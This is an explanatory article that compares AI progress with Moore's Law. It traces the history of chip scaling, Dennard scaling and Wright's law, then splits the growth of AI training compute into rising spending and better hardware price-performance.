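# Moore's Law as a model for AI progress: one exponential or several multiplied together

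## What Moore's Law says and how it came to be applied to AI

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, first put at one year and later at about two. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described the pattern in a trade magazine in 1965. He expected it to last at least ten years, and it lasted roughly fifty. It is a record of what one industry managed to do, partly because the industry came to plan around it, rather than a law of physics.

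By the 2020s, researchers, journalists and executives were describing artificial intelligence in the terms of Moore's Law, as something that doubles every so many months. The comparison has some basis, since AI runs on chips and several measures of it have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for years. But Moore counted only the components on a chip, whereas AI models improve because hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more on it and researchers find better methods. These trends grow at different rates, and their effects multiply. Evidence and arithmetic both bear on how well a single trend line can represent all three.

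### Growth at a constant rate

Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A savings account at fixed interest grows this way: the gain in dollars rises each year while the percentage stays put. There are two common ways to state the rate. One is the yearly factor, g. The other is the doubling time, T, which is the number of years the quantity takes to double. Either gives the other:

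g = 2^(1/T)

T = log 2 / log g

A doubling every two years is therefore a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, a year. (It is not 1.5, since two years of 50 per cent growth would give 2.25.) A quantity that grows by a factor of 5 a year has a doubling time of log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Falling prices work the same way, with a halving time in place of a doubling time. The conversion matters because people usually quote Moore's Law as a doubling time and AI trends often as a yearly factor. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is a doubling every nine months.

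People have called three different growth rates Moore's Law, and the differences between them compound over time. In ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, one that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold, and one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. (A factor of ten is an order of magnitude.) Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Logarithmic charts are the usual way to show both chip trends and AI trends. They make a change of rate easy to spot as a bend, but they also make large errors look small.

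### What Moore claimed in 1965 and changed in 1975

In 1965 the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying many components wired together, was a few years old and expensive. The components were transistors, which act as switches, along with resistors, diodes and capacitors. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many of them it made economic sense to put on one chip. The cost per component follows a U-shaped curve as the number of components grows. Components on the same chip share the cost of the silicon and the package, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But adding more also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, and past some point manufacturers throw away so many chips that the cost per component rises again.

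At the time, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore noted that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. His original claim was about the number of components that minimized cost, not about the largest chip that anyone could build. It rested on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The engineer Carver Mead later named the trend Moore's Law.

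In the same article, Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. That is a halving every 18 months, a slower rate than the one he gave for the number of components.

Moore's forecast was fairly accurate. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the chip-making specialist Chris Mack, recounts that by 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. That was half of what Moore had predicted, or one doubling short of the ten he had forecast.

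*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits the growth in components per chip into three factors. It starts from the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component, and runs to 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings would give an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let engineers draw everything smaller, accounted for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Over sixteen years, the three factors come to roughly 1.21, 1.24 and 1.33 a year, which multiply to about 2.

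Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought it was nearly used up. The memory chips then in development packed their components so tightly that he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, the remaining factors multiply to growth of about 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore's own estimate was a little more cautious, that growth might slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

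Moore was right about the two-year doubling time but wrong about how the industry would get there. The tightly packed memory chips failed commercially because natural background radiation disrupted them. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that the slowdown therefore came almost at once instead of around 1980, and that chips ended up with fewer components than Moore had projected.

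The decomposition has held up better, and it is directly relevant to AI. Moore himself described Moore's Law, the standard example of a single exponential, as three exponentials multiplied together, and overall growth slowed when one of them slowed.

### Three meanings of one name

Mollick argues that Moore's Law looks so accurate because people kept revising it, so it is really a series of laws that replaced one another. Debenedictis, in *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again*, takes the same revisions to mean that the law cannot "end", only change form. That may be fair as history, but it would make the law useless for forecasting, because a claim can never turn out false if its subject can change whenever the numbers fall short.

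Component density, the number of components that fit on a given area of silicon, is the measure closest to Moore's original. Moore counted components per chip, so part of his trend came from chips getting bigger. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of the transistors on a circuit every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which partly reflects the economics in Moore's 1965 version.

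The familiar 18-month version of Moore's Law describes chip speed, the number of operations a chip performs in a second, rather than the number of components. David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, reasoned that performance would double faster than the component count because the components were also getting faster. Moore himself kept to 24 months for components. For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because smaller transistors were also faster. In the mid-2000s, transistors largely stopped getting faster as they shrank, but component counts kept rising.

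People paying for AI are usually most interested in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. It need not follow the other two measures. A chip with twice the transistors at twice the price may leave it unchanged, and it can improve without transistors getting smaller. The physicist Richard Jones notes in Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* that only a fraction of the performance gain of Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use heavily for AI, came from Moore's Law in the strict sense. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them.

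### Compute, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, the developer runs the network on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts these values to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the trained network, as when somebody types a question and the network calculates an answer.

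Training an AI model and running it both consist of arithmetic, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations involved. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it.

Compute in this sense is a count of operations, not a speed. A developer can use ten times the training compute on chips no better than last year's by buying more of them or running them for longer. A chart of training compute can therefore look like a chart of Moore's Law even when much of the growth comes from companies spending more money.

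Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* contrasts training, which a developer pays for once and can spread over everything the model later does, with inference, which costs money at every use. "The cost of AI" can therefore rise and fall at the same time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training the leading language models has risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, even as the cost of getting an answer of fixed quality has dropped steeply.

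### How the analogy reached AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He described the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue a much older trend in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Instead of component counts, he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines across the twentieth century. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic chart. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

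Kurzweil explained this with a feedback loop. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and people spend more on computing as it becomes more useful. In the accompanying equations, the power of a dollar's worth of hardware and the number of dollars spent are separate quantities that each grow exponentially, and their product drives the growth of knowledge. Kurzweil argued that any one technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually flattens out, but another takes over. Jones agrees about the flattening but doubts the rest, arguing that some technologies accelerate while others stagnate or regress, and that a successor does not appear automatically.

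Kurzweil used the trend to forecast when machines would match human intelligence. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2×10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He added that such hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his later book predicted that the hardware and software would be ready for computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that they could converse indistinguishably from a human.

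Hardware has fallen short of Kurzweil's forecast. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the latest machine on his chart managed 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.35×10^14 for $1,000, which is about 1/150 of the forecast. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds a gap of two orders of magnitude on Kurzweil's own data. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, because the 2001 forecast assumed a kind of neural-network calculation that Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind. Still, he now describes the chart as a straight line, and its two ends (0.000007 calculations a second per dollar in 1939, 135 billion now) imply a doubling about every year and a half. Growth has been exponential, but without the acceleration that made Kurzweil's theory distinctive.

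In the same interview, Kurzweil estimates that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations a second, 20,000 times less than his 2001 figure. A hundredfold error in the hardware forecast hardly matters if the estimate of how much hardware intelligence needs can change by more than that.

More recently, the analogy has been applied to prices. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI with Moore's Law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months". In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold yearly fall, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*. However, Epoch AI's series for the cost of computing stops in 2001, so the comparison leaves out computing costs since then.

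The rate at which AI prices fall depends heavily on what is being priced. Epoch AI held a test score fixed and looked for the cheapest model that reached it. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies bill for AI, within classes of models. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest class and every 1.55 years in the middle one, moderately faster than Moore's two years. Holding performance fixed makes sense because, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress*, much of the progress on advanced tests has come from using more expensive models.

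The third use applies the name to what AI can do. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* presents the resulting trend, a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as the successor to Moore's. A New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express also opens with Moore and then discusses METR's chart, though it warns that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. AI Digest's extrapolation is already out of date. It predicts eight-hour tasks for 2027, but the same AI Digest article, updated in March 2026, says agents can complete coding tasks of more than fourteen hours.

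In common units, the claims compare as follows.

| Quantity | Source | Doubling or halving time | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip at minimum cost | Moore, 1965 | 12 months | 2 |
| Components per chip | Moore, 1975 | 24 months | 1.41 |
| Chip performance | Popular version, quoted by Mollick | 18 months | 1.59 |
| Computing per dollar | Kurzweil, 2001 | 12 months, and shortening | 2, and rising |
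| Price per token, cheapest models (falling) | Du | 13 months | 1.9 |
| Price of a fixed test score (falling) | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 3.2 months | 13 |
| Length of task completed half the time | METR, in AI Digest | 7 months | 3.3 |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things and partly overlap. Components are physical objects that anyone can count, while a test score or task length depends on which questions or tasks somebody chose. The 13-fold fall in the price of an answer already includes whatever the chips contributed, so it doesn't show that AI prices improved about nine times as much as chips did.

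Comparing AI progress to Moore's Law requires specifying what is doubling, why it is doubling, and what results. In Moore's 1975 account, the number of components on a chip was doubling because chips were getting bigger, lines finer and packing tighter, and electronics became cheaper as a result. In AI, training compute can double because chips improved or because a company bought twice as many, and those causes have different limits. Researchers also have no agreed sense in which doubling the compute makes a model twice as capable.

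## Why the chip trend held for decades and then weakened

Moore expected two of the three trends behind the growth in components per chip to continue after 1975. The third, cleverer packing, was running out. Chips could keep getting bigger because the defects that ruined large ones had no fundamental cause, and manufacturers would keep removing them as long as it was profitable. Circuit lines could also keep getting finer. They had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and Moore foresaw no basic physical problem until they reached about 1.

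Memory chips then developed much as this suggests, with nearly all the growth in components coming from finer lines and larger chips. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. For decades, much of the value of smaller transistors also came from faster switching and lower power use, which a component count doesn't measure. The end of those two benefits changed computing more than any slowdown in the count.

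### Dennard scaling

In a transistor, a voltage on a terminal called the gate lets current flow through a channel beneath it, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) analyzes what happens when engineers shrink the whole device in proportion. They divide the voltages and every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, by a factor κ, and multiply the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts by κ. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like the larger one.

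The benefits follow in a few steps. Capacitance, the charge a circuit must move for each volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by κ²/κ = κ. The current also falls by κ. The time to switch is voltage times capacitance divided by current:

delay: (1/κ × 1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

The power a circuit uses is voltage times current:

power: 1/κ × 1/κ = 1/κ²

The circuit's area has also shrunk by a factor of κ², so the power and heat per square millimetre don't change. Each generation of chips typically cut lengths by about 30 per cent, which makes κ about 1.4. Engineers could then fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast, which gave 2.8 times the computing at the same power.

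Dennard's group at IBM tested the recipe by building transistors with κ = 5. When they rescaled the axes by five, the small transistors' electrical behaviour closely matched that of the large ones. But a transistor below its threshold voltage, the point at which it turns on, still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The steepness of that exponential did not scale, because it depends on temperature rather than on the transistor's size. The group considered lowering the chip's absolute temperature in proportion to its size, but a fivefold shrink would have meant running it at about −213 °C instead of room temperature, and the cold would have upset the other scaling rules.

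Leakage was mainly a worry for memory chips in 1974, but thirty years later it ended the practice of lowering voltages as transistors shrank. The threshold voltage has to fall with the supply voltage, or transistors get slower. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). The small transistors of 1974 had a threshold of 0.4 volts, and another fivefold reduction, to 0.08 volts, would multiply leakage by more than 1,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, leakage was already a significant part of total power, and lowering the voltage further would have raised the power needed for a given performance.

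The insulating layer was nearing its minimum thickness as well. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the lower limits at about 1 volt for the supply and about seven atoms for the insulating layer, which leaks too if it is any thinner. Manufacturers got around the thickness limit in 2007 by using a different insulating material, but the voltage limit remained.

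Shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage still fits more of them into each square millimetre, but the heat per square millimetre now rises too. The table compares shrinking by a factor of κ under the 1974 scaling rules with the same shrink at constant voltage, optimistically assuming that speed still rises by a factor of κ.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | κ² |
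| Speed | κ | κ |
| Energy per operation | 1/κ³ | 1/κ |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | κ² |

With κ at 1.4, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation and quadruples in two.

The industry had followed the recipe only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) shows that processors ran at a constant 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, which was possible because the industry had switched to a type of circuit that used less power. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size for less than a decade. Meanwhile, designers doubled clock speeds every generation, though shrinking alone provided only a factor of 1.4, and power density rose 30-fold. So chips were already running hot when voltage stopped falling, and the easy gains in speed ended abruptly.

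### More cores and specialised chips

Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles a second in the first IBM PC to more than 3 billion in the early 2000s, then levelled off. Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores running at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage.

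Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that by lowering the voltage modestly over two generations, a manufacturer could fit four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power. Each would be about 32 per cent faster, giving 5.3 times the computing. Under the original scaling rules, two generations would have given four times as many processors at twice the speed, or eight times the computing.

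The extra cores only help if the work can be divided. A program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that must run in order can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it has. Much ordinary software has this limit. Training a neural network mostly consists of multiplications that can run side by side, so AI lost less than most uses of computing when single processors stopped getting faster.

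The other solution was to specialise. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy on overhead, such as working out which instruction comes next, and hardware built for one kind of task can skip a lot of that. Horowitz and colleagues noted that reformulating a problem so that it needs less computation can cut the power for a task by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, and that specialised hardware can improve speed and energy use together. But each such gain applies to one kind of work and requires someone who understands that work. After 2005, improvements in how chips organise their work, rather than in how tightly they pack components, replaced part of the gains that had come from lowering voltage. These improvements also allowed the price-performance of AI chips to keep rising after Dennard scaling ended.

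### A forecast that became a schedule

Physics made shrinking transistors worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why the industry shrank them at such a regular pace. The pace in the early years can't have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, a common explanation in which companies expected a doubling every two years, planned for it and so produced it. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast.

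The early trend was also less regular than it looked. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only those near the limit of what was possible, and he could find none in those years. Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977 without that qualification, and readers took the trend to be unbroken.

Mollick argues that competition from Japan then turned the trend into a schedule that chipmakers had to keep. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government spent a quarter of a billion dollars on a joint research programme with the country's five main electronics companies. American manufacturers ran into delays with the 64K memory chip, which stored four times as much as the previous generation, because they tried to introduce techniques they would need for the following one. Japanese companies improved their existing designs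 and reached the market almost two years earlier. The first companies to reach the market could raise production and cut prices, while latecomers had to match those prices at higher cost. Companies that fell behind the usual pace lost their market, even if they were late because they had tried to jump ahead.

A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many suppliers, all ready at about the same time. This coordination became explicit in the 1990s, when American chipmakers began to publish shared roadmaps that set out the dimensions and properties each future generation would need and the year it was due. An international roadmap followed, and engineers designed to it. For example, when Dennard and colleagues studied a possible future transistor in 2006, they took the thickness of its silicon layer from the roadmap.

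The self-fulfilling account plausibly explains why the doubling was regular, since a shared target discourages companies from going much slower or much faster. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the doubling was possible at all. Chipmakers wanted faster clocks as much as they wanted more transistors, and had sold processors on clock speed for years, yet clock speeds stalled once they could no longer lower the voltage.

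### The research behind a steady pace

Keeping to the schedule took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" holds the growth rate for Moore's Law constant at 35 per cent a year. (This is the continuous rate, log 2 / 2, equivalent to multiplying by 1.41 each year.) To estimate the number of researchers, the paper adds up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divides by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is the number of people the money could have hired, though companies spent part of it on equipment.

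By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which companies' research is counted. Companies such as IBM and Samsung do many things besides making processors, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. Different versions of the estimate give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971 with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth.

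The blog Nintil suggested that Intel may have become worse at research, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Intel dominates the spending data, and AMD improved its processors faster in the late 2010s on a much smaller budget. Nintil therefore left out chip designers and counted only the equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others. Effective research effort still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015. That is faster than the 18-fold rise over 43 years, though some of it probably reflects TSMC's growth from a minor manufacturer into a leading one.

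A deeper objection is to how research productivity is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. It is therefore unsurprising, on this view, that the latest doubling took some 25 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

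The objection is a fair point about the word "productivity", but it makes little difference to a forecast. On either reading, the doubling continued because research effort kept growing, so a forecaster who extends the line also assumes that somebody will keep paying for that growth. Formal growth models address the general question of how output responds to research effort.

### Wright's law

Moore's Law makes progress a function of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed a different rule, based on the cost of building aeroplanes. Wright's law makes cost a power of cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

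cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.5, for example, every doubling cuts the cost by 29 per cent. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Under this rule, time alone has no effect, so a factory that stands idle for a decade makes no progress.

The two rules seem to describe quite different worlds, but the economist Devendra Sahal noticed that they are often impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that it is proportional to exp(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

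cost ∝ (exp(gt))^(−w) = exp(−wgt)

If production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law gives an exponential fall in cost over time, which is Moore's Law with a rate of w times g, where w is the exponent in Wright's law. Both rules fit the same data equally well until production growth changes. With w at 0.5 and g at 0.4 a year, cost halves every 3.5 years. If g then drops to 0.2, Wright's law predicts a halving every 6.9 years, while an extended Moore's Law still predicts 3.5. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.7.

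In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted cost for each technology. They fitted each rule to the data up to a given year, compared its predictions with what happened later, and repeated this for every possible starting year.

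Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's Law was nearly as accurate. The difference was largest for long-range forecasts, where it was still only borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the rules. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted values of w, the exponent in Wright's law, were close to what Sahal's formula predicts from the rates at which costs fell and production grew.

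Wright's rule won narrowly, but the test gave it the actual level of production in the later year, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Production rarely fell in any of the 62 technologies, so the data contain few of the cases that would show which rule is right about causes. For chips, output and research budgets both grew fairly steadily over time, so we can't tell from the historical trend whether time, output or research spending kept it steady.

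The same paper illustrates how quickly such forecasts become uncertain. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to extend an exponential trend for the cost of home solar electricity. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error grows from a factor of two after eleven years to a factor of five after twenty-one, even for a technology with a long and fairly regular record.

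### Transistor scaling in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. Logic density, the number of transistors per unit area in the parts of a chip that do calculations, grew by about 50 per cent a year between 1998 and 2010 but much more slowly afterwards, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*. In 2023 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, put the doubling time for transistors at about three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*.

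Only three companies can make the most advanced chips, and all three began producing what they call 2-nanometre-class chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates Samsung's start to the middle of the year, Intel's to November and TSMC's to December. These names no longer describe any physical length. The finest wires in current processes are about 24 to 26 nanometres apart.

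Each new generation now increases density by much less than a doubling. Intel reports a density gain of 1.3 times for its newest process and expects the same from the next one, around 2028. TSMC's next full generation after its 2-nanometre process, N2, is A14, also due in 2028. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* puts A14's gain in logic density at about 1.23 times. At that rate, with two to three years between generations, density doubles every seven to ten years. TSMC (2026) says A13, a further shrink planned for 2029, saves another 6 per cent of area.

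The gains in speed and power have shrunk too. TSMC promises in *An Innovation Pioneer* that A14 will either run up to 15 per cent faster than N2 at the same power or use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Under Dennard scaling, one generation made circuits 40 per cent faster and halved their power at the same time. A14 seems to be on schedule. In *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, Shilov (2026) reported in late November that customers could start designing chips for it. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) notes that another TSMC process, A16, has slipped from late 2026 to 2027.

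The long-range plans rely on stacking transistors. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers, expects manufacturers to start placing the two types of transistor in a circuit on top of each other in the 2030s. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) and DonanımHaber give slightly different dates for the later steps, which suggests the dates are not firm. DonanımHaber splits the expected gain in density into separate factors, much as Moore did in 1975. Density would rise by a factor of 10 to 12 in total. Finer wires would contribute a factor of about 3.2, and stacking and better design would have to supply the remaining factor.

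Larger chips, the remaining item on Moore's list, have returned in another form, as manufacturers join several smaller chips, or chiplets, in one package. Demand for AI is driving much of this work. TSMC already makes packages more than five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Cerebras goes further and turns a whole silicon wafer into a single processor, although Shivam, in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, describes the result as expensive and highly specialised. These methods keep the number of transistors in a product rising, but largely by using more silicon, whereas shrinking made each transistor much cheaper by fitting more of them on the same silicon.

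## How the growth of training compute divides into hardware and money

Although transistors now shrink slowly, a dollar still buys more AI computing each year than the year before. That alone would let developers train larger models every year on a constant budget. But their budgets have grown as well, and the compute behind a model depends on both:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

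Operations per dollar mostly follows price-performance, but it also depends on how long an owner keeps a chip in service and how much of that time the chip is in use. Training compute equals spending times operations per dollar, so the growth factors of the two multiply. If a company doubles its spending and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, its training compute triples.

### Measured growth as of November 2026

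In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of training compute for leading language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the growth of training cost at 3.5. The performance per dollar of AI chips had grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the measured growth in compute. To see how much of it is money, it helps to count doublings, because doublings add up where factors multiply. (This is the same as taking logarithms.) Growth by a factor of 3.5 is 1.8 doublings a year, and growth by 1.49 is 0.6. So about three quarters of the growth comes from spending more.

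The compute trend covers models that were among the five largest at release, and Epoch AI gives it a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. For the chip trend, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides by their total price in constant dollars. The data cover 24 kinds of chip over the twelve quarters to the end of 2025, and the confidence interval is 1.36 to 1.66.

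The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck. The periods differ, and the chip figure covers chips that companies bought for any AI work, not only for training the largest models. The units also differ slightly, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, but a count of training compute would double. Developers who switch to shorter numbers therefore gain more operations per dollar than the 1.49 implies.

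Comparing two models over a single period avoids the mismatch. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.1×10^23 operations and cost $2 million to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5×10^26 operations and cost $500 million. Compute rose 1,600-fold, cost 250-fold and operations per dollar about 6.5-fold. Higher spending again accounts for three quarters of the doublings in compute.

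An older estimate from the same source puts cost growth lower, at 2.4 times a year, based on models released since 2016. It spreads the cost of the computers over the training period. About half of that cost is AI chips, and the rest is other hardware and energy. The table shows this estimate and some other combinations. In every row but the first and last, two of the growth rates are estimates and the third is calculated from the identity. In the first row, compute is the product 5.2, and the last row comes from the two models.

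| Case | Compute, factor a year | Spending | Operations per dollar | Money's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of November 2026 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.49 | 76% |
| Slower, longer-run chip trend | 5 | 3.7 | 1.35 | 81% |
| Low end for compute, high end for chips | 4 | 2.4 | 1.66 | 63% |
| Older cost trend, compute since 2018 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 61% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 75% |

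Three quarters is therefore a reasonable central figure, but not a precise one. Money contributes more than hardware in every case.

### Chips, speed and time

Training compute also divides into physical quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved

The last term is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI in 2012, shows how the formula works. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved a third of that:

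2 × (1.58×10^12) × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 = 5×10^17 operations

Counting the operations directly from the network's design gives 4.7×10^17, so the estimate is a good one.

Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at 3.8×10^25 operations, about 80 million times AlexNet's. It used about 8,000 times as many chips as AlexNet. Faster chips, a longer run and any change in the share of peak speed the chips achieved must account for the remaining factor of about 10,000.

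For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three terms. The shares below again count doublings.

| Term | Growth, factor a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 | 27% |

The annual growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly. Many models lack at least one of the figures, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Epoch AI left the share of peak speed out of the breakdown. Only 22 models had an estimate of it, and it seemed to grow by a factor of about 1.1 a year. It can't add to the growth for long, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

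More chips and longer runs both cost money. This is true of a longer run even when the company already owns the chips, because it can't use them for anything else in the meantime. Together, these two terms make up 73 per cent of the growth, which is close to money's share in the first calculation. The two splits don't match exactly because faster chips usually cost more, so part of the growth in speed per chip also comes from higher spending.

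Training runs can't keep getting longer. Because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are a poor choice. Run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach nine months around 2027. To keep compute growing at the 2018 trend without longer runs, companies would have to increase the number of chips by a factor of about 2.6 a year instead of 1.7.

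### Why price-performance rises in steps

The data behind the growth rate of 1.49 a year are almost flat until mid-2024 and then climb steeply. A chip's design doesn't change once it is in production, so its price-performance improves only if its price falls. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fairly small drop. Most of the improvement comes when buyers move to a new generation of chips.

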